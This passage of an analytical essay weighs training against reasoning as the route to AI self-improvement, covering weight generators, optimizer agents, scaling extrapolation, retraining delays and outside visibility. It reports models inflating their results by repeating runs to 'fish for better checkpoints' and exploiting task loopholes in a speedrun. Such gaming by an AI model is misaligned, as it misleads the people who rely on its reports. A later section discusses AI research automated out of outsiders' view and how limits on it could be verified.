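The adapters also worked on tasks where ordinary code failed. For 33 of 100 descriptions, a Python program written by a language model got all four test examples wrong, while the adapters got 63.6% of those examples right. So generated weights can handle tasks for which nobody can state the program, and written weights have done worst on such tasks.

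Further training still improves them a lot. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) starts from the compiler's adapter, has larger models write examples of the task, and runs 100 steps of gradient descent. On a set of hard tasks, this raised accuracy from 22.4% to 83.6% but took 51 seconds instead of 3.5. The gain in accuracy would be smaller on typical tasks, because Deng and colleagues chose tasks on which the compiler alone had never produced an exact match.

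A generator may also fail to learn the general rule behind its examples. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained a generator to output networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a chosen prime. With 7 as the prime, 5 + 4 gives 2. The networks were nearly perfect for primes used in training and worked only partly for others. A designer who understands remainders can use the same method for every prime.

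Training a generator is worthwhile if people need many similar networks, since the trained generator can produce each new one with almost no computation. *Position*, a 2026 paper in favour of this approach, reports that generated weights often perform as well as weights from ordinary further training, with a small fraction of the computation. But a superintelligence that wants one network better than any that exists can't save much computation this way. To train a generator like Zhang's for a network the size of V4-Pro, it would have to run that network forwards and backwards for every example, just as in ordinary training.

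Like these generators, Astra learned by gradient descent and can now produce weights without it. But Zhang and colleagues trained their compiler for this job, whereas Astra's ability seems to be a side effect. Goworek and colleagues note that few examples of handwritten weights exist online, and suspect that the skill came from further training on tasks like coding. One clue is their finding that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra split twelve short texts into the same number of tokens. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model.

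Astra translates a plan into weights, whereas the compiler works without a plan and mixes patterns that proved useful in training. The compiler's adapters are therefore closer to trained weights, while Astra's networks count as written ones.

The bitter-lesson argument is about how the next network gets its weights, so the designer's training matters only if it has to be repeated for each new network. A defender could object that Astra's reasoning also came from training, but by that standard everything a trained mind works out would count as search, and no AI built by training could be a counterexample.

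### What people can calculate so far

| Quantity | What theory gives | What still comes from trial or data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a single linear neuron | Exact values | The examples |
| Size of the starting weights | How it should shrink as layers get wider | A constant factor |
| Learning rate | How to adjust it for width and, more recently, depth | The value for a small model, and the adjustment for more data |
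| Weights for a known algorithm | All of them, through a compiler | Nothing, once someone knows the algorithm |
| Weights for recognizing photographs or using language | Their typical size at the start of training | Almost everything else |

A superintelligence could probably add a lot to the middle column. For hidden parities, solving equations already works better than following gradients. But a formula may take more computation than the search it replaces. The least-squares formula works for a linear model of any size, but solving exactly for n weights normally takes on the order of n³ operations. For 1.6 trillion weights, as in V4-Pro, that would be about 4 × 10³⁶. Training a model of that size on 33 trillion tokens takes at most about 3 × 10²⁶, or some ten billion times fewer. This is why people often use gradient descent for large linear models even though they know the formula. A theory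 of deep networks might allow a calculation that takes far fewer operations than least squares, and it would need to do so to replace training.

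## Does understanding pay off through better training recipes?

A designer who can't calculate a network's weights may still be able to improve the process that produces them. On this view, a superintelligence would use its understanding to improve the training recipe and let gradient descent set the weights. Goedecke expects language models to help AI research in this way.

Anyone who gives this reply accepts the bitter-lesson argument's conclusion that training sets the weights, but gives up very little of the idea that an AI could improve itself by reasoning. If an AI thought of a recipe that needed a tenth of the computation, it could train a much better network on the same computers. A recipe is also much easier to reason about than weights, because the designer doesn't have to settle billions of irregular details. Karpathy's fits into 200 lines, and even the recipe for a large model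 consists mostly of data and of code that people can read.

Sutton favours general methods, so he has no reason to object to training recipes that improve through a better understanding of learning. He advises against building in facts about a particular subject, such as edges in vision, phonemes in speech or open files in chess. The hand-designed features that lost in computer vision were part of recipes, but they encoded facts of this kind. How to set the learning rate of a wide network is a fact about learning, and it is useful whatever the data.

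It is harder to say where better training methods come from. If designers find them mainly by trying many candidates, then the case for search over understanding applies to designing methods as well as to setting weights.

### An agent that rewrites the optimizer during training

The optimizer is the part of the recipe that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Researchers normally choose it in advance, and it runs unchanged until training ends. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Optimizers*, put Claude Opus 5.5 in charge of it during training. Their system, OPAL, lets the agent rewrite two programs:

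- The updater changes the weights at every step. It can use a different rule and learning rate for each group of weights.
- The analysis program measures how training is going. The raw weights and gradients would be far too much for the agent to read, so it decides for itself which statistics to compute.

One useful statistic is whether successive gradients point in similar directions. If they point in opposite directions, each step probably overshoots and the next undoes part of it. In one image generator, the agent noticed opposing gradients in a single component and reduced that component's learning rate to 0.3 and then 0.15 times the official value.

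Bai and colleagues mostly chose tasks whose recipes nobody had carefully tuned. Lower is better in all three rows of this table. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones.

| Task | Measure | Official recipe | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on Amharic | Bits per sentence of new text | 83.48 | 81.11 |
| Image generator LightningDiT-XL/1 | FID | 2.18 | 1.83 |
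| Image generator RAEv2-B | FID | 3.39 | 3.19 |

On Amharic, a simple search did slightly better than the agent. Bai and colleagues trained the model with four other learning rates, and the best of these reached 80.89. Starting from that recipe, the agent reached 80.73. So most of the possible gain came from a better learning rate, though the search needed four full training runs and the agent only one.

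Bai and colleagues also tested the agent on altered versions of a small language model's training task, with Chinese, Thai or Kyrgyz text or with smaller batches. On these versions, the agent matched or beat the best of five recipes from a public leaderboard. It gained less on the original task, for which many people had already tuned recipes.

### Deduction, trial and error

The agent made some decisions by reasoning alone. In one run, the entries in the token embedding matrix were about 15 in size. In the 16-bit format that stored them, neighbouring values near 15 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding would cancel most changes much smaller than that. This would affect more of the updates as the learning rate fell. The agent worked this out from the number format, without an experiment, and switched only that matrix to a more careful rounding method.

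The agent relied on trials to set learning rates. In the RAEv2-B run, it alternated between two rates for a few hundred steps each and compared how fast the error fell. It once wrote "My explanation from last time was wrong" and raised every rate. Later it tried 2, 2.5 and 2.75 times the official rate for about 650 steps each, and kept the rate at 2 times.

The agent also learned to protect training from corrupted data. Bai and colleagues trained an image classifier and, without telling the agent, replaced the data with random images and labels during four stretches. The classifier's accuracy fell by 50 and 66 percentage points in the first two stretches, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. The agent then wrote a filter that held back any batch whose error was far above normal. Accuracy fell by 12 points in the third stretch and did not fall in the fourth.

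The most direct comparison with search used 34 toy problems, each with two adjustable numbers. The agent could only adjust a standard method's settings, reset its momentum and move its current position. It ended, on average, within about 10⁻¹² of the lowest possible error, while the best of 382,080 fixed settings got within about 10⁻⁷. At least on problems this small, an agent that changed the recipe along the way did better than the best fixed recipe found by a huge search.

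The LightningDiT agent made about 100 decisions and cost $6.42, while the training took 74 hours on an H100, or about $510. Bai and colleagues concede that the agent would be impractical if one counted operations instead of money, because frontier models are so large. That is probably too pessimistic for this run. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10²⁰ operations in 74 hours. If the agent processed 6 million new tokens, a generous guess for $6.42, and used 100 billion weights for each, it needed about 10¹⁸ operations, or 1% of what the training used. Choosing a recipe takes little compute compared with training because each decision affects a whole group of weights for thousands of steps.

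Most experiments ran only once, so luck may explain some of the smaller gains. The agent's gains may also have come mainly from replacing an old optimizer with a newer one, which a person could have done before training started. Early in the LightningDiT run, the agent switched most of the weights from AdamW, a variant of Adam, to Muon, which makes the changes to a weight matrix about equally large in all directions.

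### How much comes from the first change?

In *RSI-Opt*, Lu, Sun and Lin (2026) tested this with a similar agent. In one condition, they kept the agent's first change to the optimizer and repeated the training without any further decisions. In another, the agent could make 20 decisions.

Lu and colleagues also gave some agents notes from earlier runs. Over five generations, a second agent studied the records of training runs on three tasks, then wrote advice and reusable code for later agents. They measured how far each result was above the original recipe's, in standard deviations of that recipe's results across runs. The agent in this table is Opus 5.5.

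| Condition | Three tasks used to write the notes | Three new machine learning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five learning rates | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent without notes, first change only | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| Agent without notes, up to 20 decisions | 10.5 | 8.7 |
| Agent with notes, first change only | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| Agent with notes, up to 20 decisions | 14.3 | 8.2 |
| Code from the notes, no agent | 9.7 | −21.8 |

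The first change accounts for most of the gain, which suggests the agent mainly applied what it already knew about optimizers. Later decisions helped only on the new tasks. The agent also did much better than a search over learning rates, even though Lu and colleagues gave the search an advantage by picking its best rate using the final test results.

The last row shows that a recipe can transfer badly to a new task. Without an agent to adapt it, the code from the notes lowered one image classifier's accuracy from 56% to 35%. The notes also became more specialized over time. On the new tasks, the score rose to 9.75 with the first generation of notes, then fell below the score without notes. The early notes contained general advice, such as lowering the learning rate to zero by the end, while later ones increasingly recorded what had worked on the three familiar tasks.

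Weaker optimizer agents benefited more. With Opus's final notes, GPT-6.1 raised its average score on the new machine learning tasks from about 0 to 6.9. Knowledge about training can therefore pass from one model to another as text, without changing either model's weights. But the notes made GPT-6.1 worse at one of the three tasks, so a designer would still have to check them on each new task.

### Reading the network while it learns

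A designer could watch the error during training and also look inside the network to find out what it has failed to learn. Interpretability research usually examines finished networks, but doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that uses similar methods during training. When the agent finds a weakness, it can change the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. All the results here come from the company's own account.

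Many of its changes add small programs to the network as new layers, which doubleAI calls code layers. The agent writes these programs, and gradient descent trains the rest, including how much the network relies on each program.

One experiment used CLRS-Text, a set of exercises based on classical algorithms such as sorting. A transformer trained on it solved problems of the sizes it had seen but often failed at sizes in between, even after twice as much training. Adding code layers during training raised accuracy at the in-between sizes from 33% to 79%.

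This is a large gain, but classical algorithms are the easiest case for a designer because people already know the exact procedures. The code layers resemble the calculators that other agents have attached to language models, and they build in knowledge of the subject, which Sutton warned against. The approach would be more useful to a superintelligence if the agent could also fix weaknesses that nobody has a procedure for.

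A second result comes closer to self-improvement. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, acting as the agent, added a code layer to its own network that reads the network's internal state. Its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%, a gain of only about four problems out of about 60. Mathematics is a broader skill than sorting, but the model was already good at it. As with the Qwen edit, the new layer may have removed an obstacle rather than added an ability.

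### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Search has also produced good recipes without a reasoning agent. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used it to find a new rule for learning from rewards. People had designed the earlier rules, such as PPO, by deciding what an agent should predict and how it should change after a success or a failure. Oh and colleagues left these decisions to another neural network and trained that network too:

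1. Many game-playing agents learn in different environments, all using the current rule. Each agent chooses moves and also makes predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. The rule is a network that looks at an agent's outputs and rewards and sets new targets for its moves and predictions. The agent adjusts its weights towards these targets.
3. After several such adjustments, gradient descent changes the rule's own weights so that agents using it will earn more reward.

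The resulting rule beat every existing one on Atari games, a standard test. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, on a scale where a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on games not used in the search, which suggests that its score did not just reflect a close fit to the 57 Atari games used in both the search and the test. A search over 103 environments produced a stronger rule.

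Oh and colleagues had to study the rule to find out what its predictions meant. Some are about upcoming large rewards or how uncertain the agent will be about its next moves. Nobody had to think of these predictions in advance, though people might have.

Reinforcement learning rules are an example of the bitter lesson applied to training recipes. Researchers had refined these rules by hand for decades, and then a search that could use more computation and more varied games found a better one. This result also weakens the idea that recipes are short and readable, because the discovered rule is itself a set of trained weights.

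Still, people designed the search. They chose the rule's inputs, what it could change and how to measure success. A superintelligence might design a much better search, and its understanding would then help through that search rather than through a rule it wrote itself.

### Can language models invent a better recipe?

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether language models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen SDPO, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

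Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, and that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Scores vary by chance, so the best of ten equally good runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A designer that does this can't tell whether a good idea or luck raised the score, however well it reasons.

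Newer models did better but still didn't match SDPO, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score among them by rebuilding part of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. So even a designer who knows the right idea may need a lot of trial and error to make it work.

The test makes the models look worse because Owen and Bye compared them with a method that had succeeded well enough to publish. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, and most researchers would probably not have matched SDPO with 3,000 GPU-hours either. The test covers only one method, and models are changing quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measuring what models can do in AI research is also becoming harder.

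Models seem to do better when experiments are quick. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which three models tried to shorten the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU. Fable 5 beat the existing record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. Each training run takes only seconds, so a model can test many changes. It can't do that with a recipe for a large language model, because each run may take weeks.

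### Why a small experiment can mislead

Researchers can test recipes on small models, but the best recipe for a small model may not be the best for a large one.

Training error often falls in a regular way as computation increases. After subtracting the part that no model can remove, the error is roughly

error = a × C^(−α)

where C is the computation, and a and α depend on the recipe. Suppose an old recipe has α = 0.08 and a new one has α = 0.10. To find how much computation the new recipe saves, set the two errors equal. The old recipe then needs more computation than the new one by a factor that grows in proportion to C^0.2, where C is what the old recipe uses. If C is 100,000 times as large, the factor is 10 times as large.

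Now suppose the new recipe needs twice as much computation as the old one in a small experiment, so the factor is 0.5. At 100,000 times the scale, the factor would be 5, and the new recipe would need only a fifth as much computation. A sensible researcher would reject it based on the small experiment alone.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this growing advantage. An earlier study had estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given language model performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing innovations from small transformers one at a time. Most of the innovations reduced computation by less than a factor of 2, and changes to the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

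The innovations also overlapped. Multiplying their separate gains, including the gain from switching to transformers, gives a factor of 21.7, but their combined gain was only a factor of 7.9. Even after adding estimates for better data and other changes that the experiments didn't cover, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at a high error to 29 times at a lower one. They extrapolated this trend to the amount of computation used for a large model in 2023.

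| Source of progress | Estimated saving in computation at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between weights and training data | 3.7 times |
| The other innovations counted | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

Savings multiply, so they are easier to compare in doublings. The estimated total is about 11.7 doublings, of which 10.4, or 88%, came from the changes in the first two rows, and the value of both changes depends on scale.

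These figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way. They also note that researchers have spent years tuning transformers, and that LSTMs might do better with as much tuning. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better data might explain part of the difference.

A clever designer's main problem is recognizing a good idea. At small scale, a change as important as the transformer can look only moderately better than many minor ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation would make such changes harder to discover and to use.

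### How many large experiments would a superintelligence need?

A designer can reduce the risk by testing each recipe at several sizes and extrapolating. If the final training run uses 1 unit of computation, tests at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that scale use a total of 0.111 units. Testing 50 candidate recipes this way takes more computation than five final runs, while testing 5 takes about half as much as one. Understanding therefore saves a lot of computation if the designer can use it to rule out candidates without testing them.

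Theory already lets people avoid large experiments for some settings, such as learning rates, by tuning them on a small model and carrying them over to a large one. Lu and colleagues' note-writing agent did something similar. It guessed that the Muon optimizer would improve an image generator and tested this on a much smaller setup, where the error fell from 0.188 to 0.174. When later agents used the change in the actual task, the score rose from about 9 standard deviations above the original recipe to about 19. But the actual task also fit on a single GPU, so the result didn't have to carry over very far.

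The second row of the table shows a failed extrapolation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used experiments on fairly small models to work out how to divide computation between a larger network and more data. They recommended putting too much into the network. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, and the difference between the two recommendations grows with scale.

Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three causes. The models were small, the weight count left out the weights that represent tokens, and every run used the same warm-up period, which was too long for the smallest models. A more careful designer might have noticed the last two without training a large model. So even this case gives some support to the idea that better understanding can replace expensive experiments.

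Understanding can't replace all measurements. The value of α probably depends on the data as well as the recipe, and nobody can calculate it for human language from first principles. A superintelligence would have to measure it or find a way to derive it from the statistics of the text. It might need far fewer measurements than people do, just as it might need far less text to learn a vocabulary.

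An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how better algorithms might have to wait for more computation:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. With A = 50 and T = 100, capability is 5,000. If automated researchers raised A to 1,000, capability would only double, to 10,000, because T would now be the limit. This is a deliberately extreme case, and real algorithms probably don't stop helping so abruptly.

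The appendix gives another explanation for why past progress depended so much on scale. Researchers knew that computation was growing quickly, so they may have looked mainly for methods that would do well with more of it. If so, past progress is weak evidence of how much better small-scale recipes could be, because few people were looking for them. A superintelligence with a fixed number of computers would have a reason to look for them and could test them at close to full size.

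## What changes if an AI improves itself by training rather than rewriting?

A better training recipe helps only once someone has trained a new model with it, which takes time, chips and data. By contrast, once a seed AI had worked out a better version of its own program, it could restart as that version within minutes and begin looking for the next improvement.

| | An AI rewrites its program | An AI trains a successor |
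|---|---|---|
| Time per generation | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
| Data | Whatever it already has | Text, practice problems or records of real work |
| Computers | The machine it runs on | Many chips, for experiments and for the final run |
| How it finds out what works | By checking or testing the new code | By training models of several sizes |
| What outsiders could see | Little, until the AI behaves differently | Chip orders, data centres and power use |

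Training a leading model can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* It may also take a lot of hardware. In a 2025 analysis, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought imagined that the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10²⁹ operations to train over 100 days. That would require about 29 million H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Even at $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $140 billion, though the same training would cost less on newer chips.

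### How much would retraining slow things down?

Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do all AI research and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Davidson calls the analysis a rough research note and makes two estimates.

The first starts from how quickly progress would accelerate without retraining. Better software means better AI researchers, but good ideas become harder to find. Davidson's middle estimate is that software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles.

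Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, so the whole cycle only becomes twice as fast if retraining also takes half the time. When a training recipe becomes twice as efficient, the AI can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. If it uses one doubling to halve the training time, it needs six doublings of software efficiency instead of five to double the pace, and acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the AI now needs two, so the delay matters more in the most extreme scenarios.

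The second estimate comes from a spreadsheet model in which AI suddenly takes over all AI research when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long capabilities take to reach infinity in the model. Davidson expects some real limit to stop progress before then.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
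|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the revised spreadsheet estimate, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take two to three times as long. The first estimate gave a much smaller delay because it was calculated as if training runs had already been getting shorter for years as progress sped up. In the spreadsheet, training runs are still long when the explosion begins.

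The spreadsheet doesn't isolate the effect of retraining very well. In the version with retraining, half of the compute goes to training and half to research, while in the other version research gets all of it, so some of the delay comes from doing less research. In the spreadsheet, new training also adds to the training the AI has already had, so a company that had to start each generation from random weights could face a longer delay.

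### Better models or shorter training?

Much depends on how an AI uses a better recipe, as a simple example shows. Suppose the first model took three months to train, and the recipe doubles in efficiency with each generation. Researchers find each improvement while the previous model is training, so only training takes time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the recipe's efficiency.

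If training always takes three months, effective compute doubles every three months. If the AI uses every doubling to shorten training, the runs take 1.5 months, then 0.75 and so on, but the models never get better. If it splits each doubling equally between shorter training and better models, training time falls by a factor of √2 and effective compute rises by the same factor. The nth new model then takes 3/2^(n/2) months to train and has 2^(n/2) times the effective compute of the original model.

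| Effective compute, compared with the first model | Training always takes 3 months | Half of each doubling shortens training | The same, but training never takes less than three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 6 months | 5.4 months | 5.4 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 6.8 months | 6.9 months |
| 256 times | 24 months | 7.2 months | 9.9 months |

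Shortening the runs makes progress slightly slower at first and much faster later. But to reach 256 times in 7.2 months, the AI would have to train its last model in under nine hours. In the last column, training time stops falling at about three weeks, and each doubling after that goes entirely into better models. Effective compute still doubles four times as fast as in the first column, but the pace no longer increases.

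Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proves a general version of this. If every generation takes the same time, capabilities can grow faster and faster but can't reach infinity by any fixed date, however large each improvement is. They can reach it only if the generations shorten quickly enough. Ord expects generations to have some minimum length, which would prevent this, but he points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

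The example also assumes that researchers find each doubling before the previous run ends. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months. At that rate, finding a doubling takes longer than the three-month training run, so shorter runs would help little until AI sped up the research itself.

### The experiments behind each model

Finding better recipes also takes more compute than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final runs and 90% into experiments. Even if the final runs had used no compute, OpenAI would have had only 11% more for experiments.

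Some economists therefore consider experiments a tighter limit than retraining. A company with 90 units of compute for experiments and 10 for its final training run can do nine full-size experiments. If it finds a recipe twice as efficient and uses it to train a better model with the same 10 units, it can still do only nine. If it trains a model only as good as before, which now takes 5 units, it can do 18. So a company can never do more full-size experiments because of a better recipe if it always trains the best model it can.

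Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which describes how the companies' mix of staff and chips changes with wages and chip prices. If it is above 1, researchers can replace compute fairly easily, and if it is 0, they can't replace it at all.

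Counting raw compute gave an elasticity of 2.58, while counting full-size experiments gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the second figure is right, millions of AI researchers would soon run out of useful things to do without more chips.

The second result rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which means the number of full-size experiments in their data never changes. They say this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has shifted over time.

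Davidson had discussed the general objection a few months earlier in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A standard economic formula gives the pace of progress as

pace = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where C is compute, L is research labour and ρ measures how well one replaces the other. Both C and L are 1 today. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards 0 as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For American manufacturing, ρ is about −0.4, which gives a maximum of about 6 times today's pace. Estimates from across the economy give maximums between 2 and 100.

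Davidson thinks a maximum below 10 is implausible for AI research. The estimates describe what happens when factories hire somewhat more workers, not when researchers become far more numerous, faster and smarter. He also argues that full-size experiments can't matter as much as critics think, because algorithms kept improving over the previous ten years even though fewer such experiments were possible. Training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

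This is a good argument against a strict limit. But total compute was growing quickly throughout those years, and the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale, so the same progress might not have been possible on a fixed number of chips. Davidson gives only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

Later estimates are also divided. They can be summarized by a number, r, which is above 1 if a growing AI workforce outpaces the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with r in that range and no other limits, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But Ho and Whitfill also find that allowing for limited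 compute reduces r about threefold, to below 1. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to settle the question.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different test, in which progress sustains its own acceleration only if each one-point rise on a broad index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The current figure is roughly 9%, though it has been rising.

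### Improvements that don't need a new model

An AI doesn't have to retrain from scratch to improve. Companies already improve finished models by fine-tuning them (training them a little more on selected data) and giving them better tools. They also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Davidson left such methods out of the spreadsheet, but says large enough gains from them could allow a very fast explosion without full retraining.

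Some of these methods reduce the compute needed to run the AI rather than make it more capable, a distinction that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day's work by a human researcher takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough to run 20 million AI researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. A distilled model that did the same work with half the compute would double this workforce in the time it took to distil it.

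Extra researchers could restore much of the speed expected of an AI that rewrites itself, but they would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. They would be most useful for work that needs few experiments, such as writing faster code.

Direct weight edits can also be quick. Astra repaired Qwen's reasoning loops in eight hours, but a fault of that kind needs fixing only once.

Ord expects this to be a general pattern. Improving the program around a model may take seconds, improving its pretraining takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quickest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord thinks they would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

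Suppose that, within days of each training run, quick improvements make a model as good as one with four times the effective compute, and then run out. If retraining doubles effective compute every three months, successive models reach 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1, 2 and 4. The AI stays six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, but it improves no faster unless the better models also shorten the next round of research or training. The older picture would fully apply only if each quick improvement kept making the next one easier. The Qwen models' edits to their own weights didn't build on one another in this way.

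### What could outsiders notice?

New hardware is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at four to five years for a Meta data centre of more than 1.5 gigawatts, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power, cooling and networking also limit how much of a software improvement a company can use.

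A software explosion would by definition use chips that a company already has. From outside a finished data centre, a final training run may look much like experiments or ordinary service to customers. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic has voluntarily reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, including on how much training runs and experiments limit progress. Ord suggests that companies report how long each generation takes.

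In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects progress to be more visible because of the data it needs. Books describe how to negotiate a deal or run a company, but they rarely record each step and its result. Reed argues that AI companies can get such records only by putting their models to work in the economy, where everyone can see them. Forethought has examined possible data shortages and doubts that they would stop an intelligence explosion. Even if Reed is right, AI could improve rapidly at AI research, because it can test new training recipes inside the data centre.

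Visibility also affects whether governments could enforce limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the proposal. A cap on training compute would work best if every improvement required a large run. If training methods became twice as efficient, the cap would have to be halved to block the same models, and an eight-hour weight edit would fall far below any cap.
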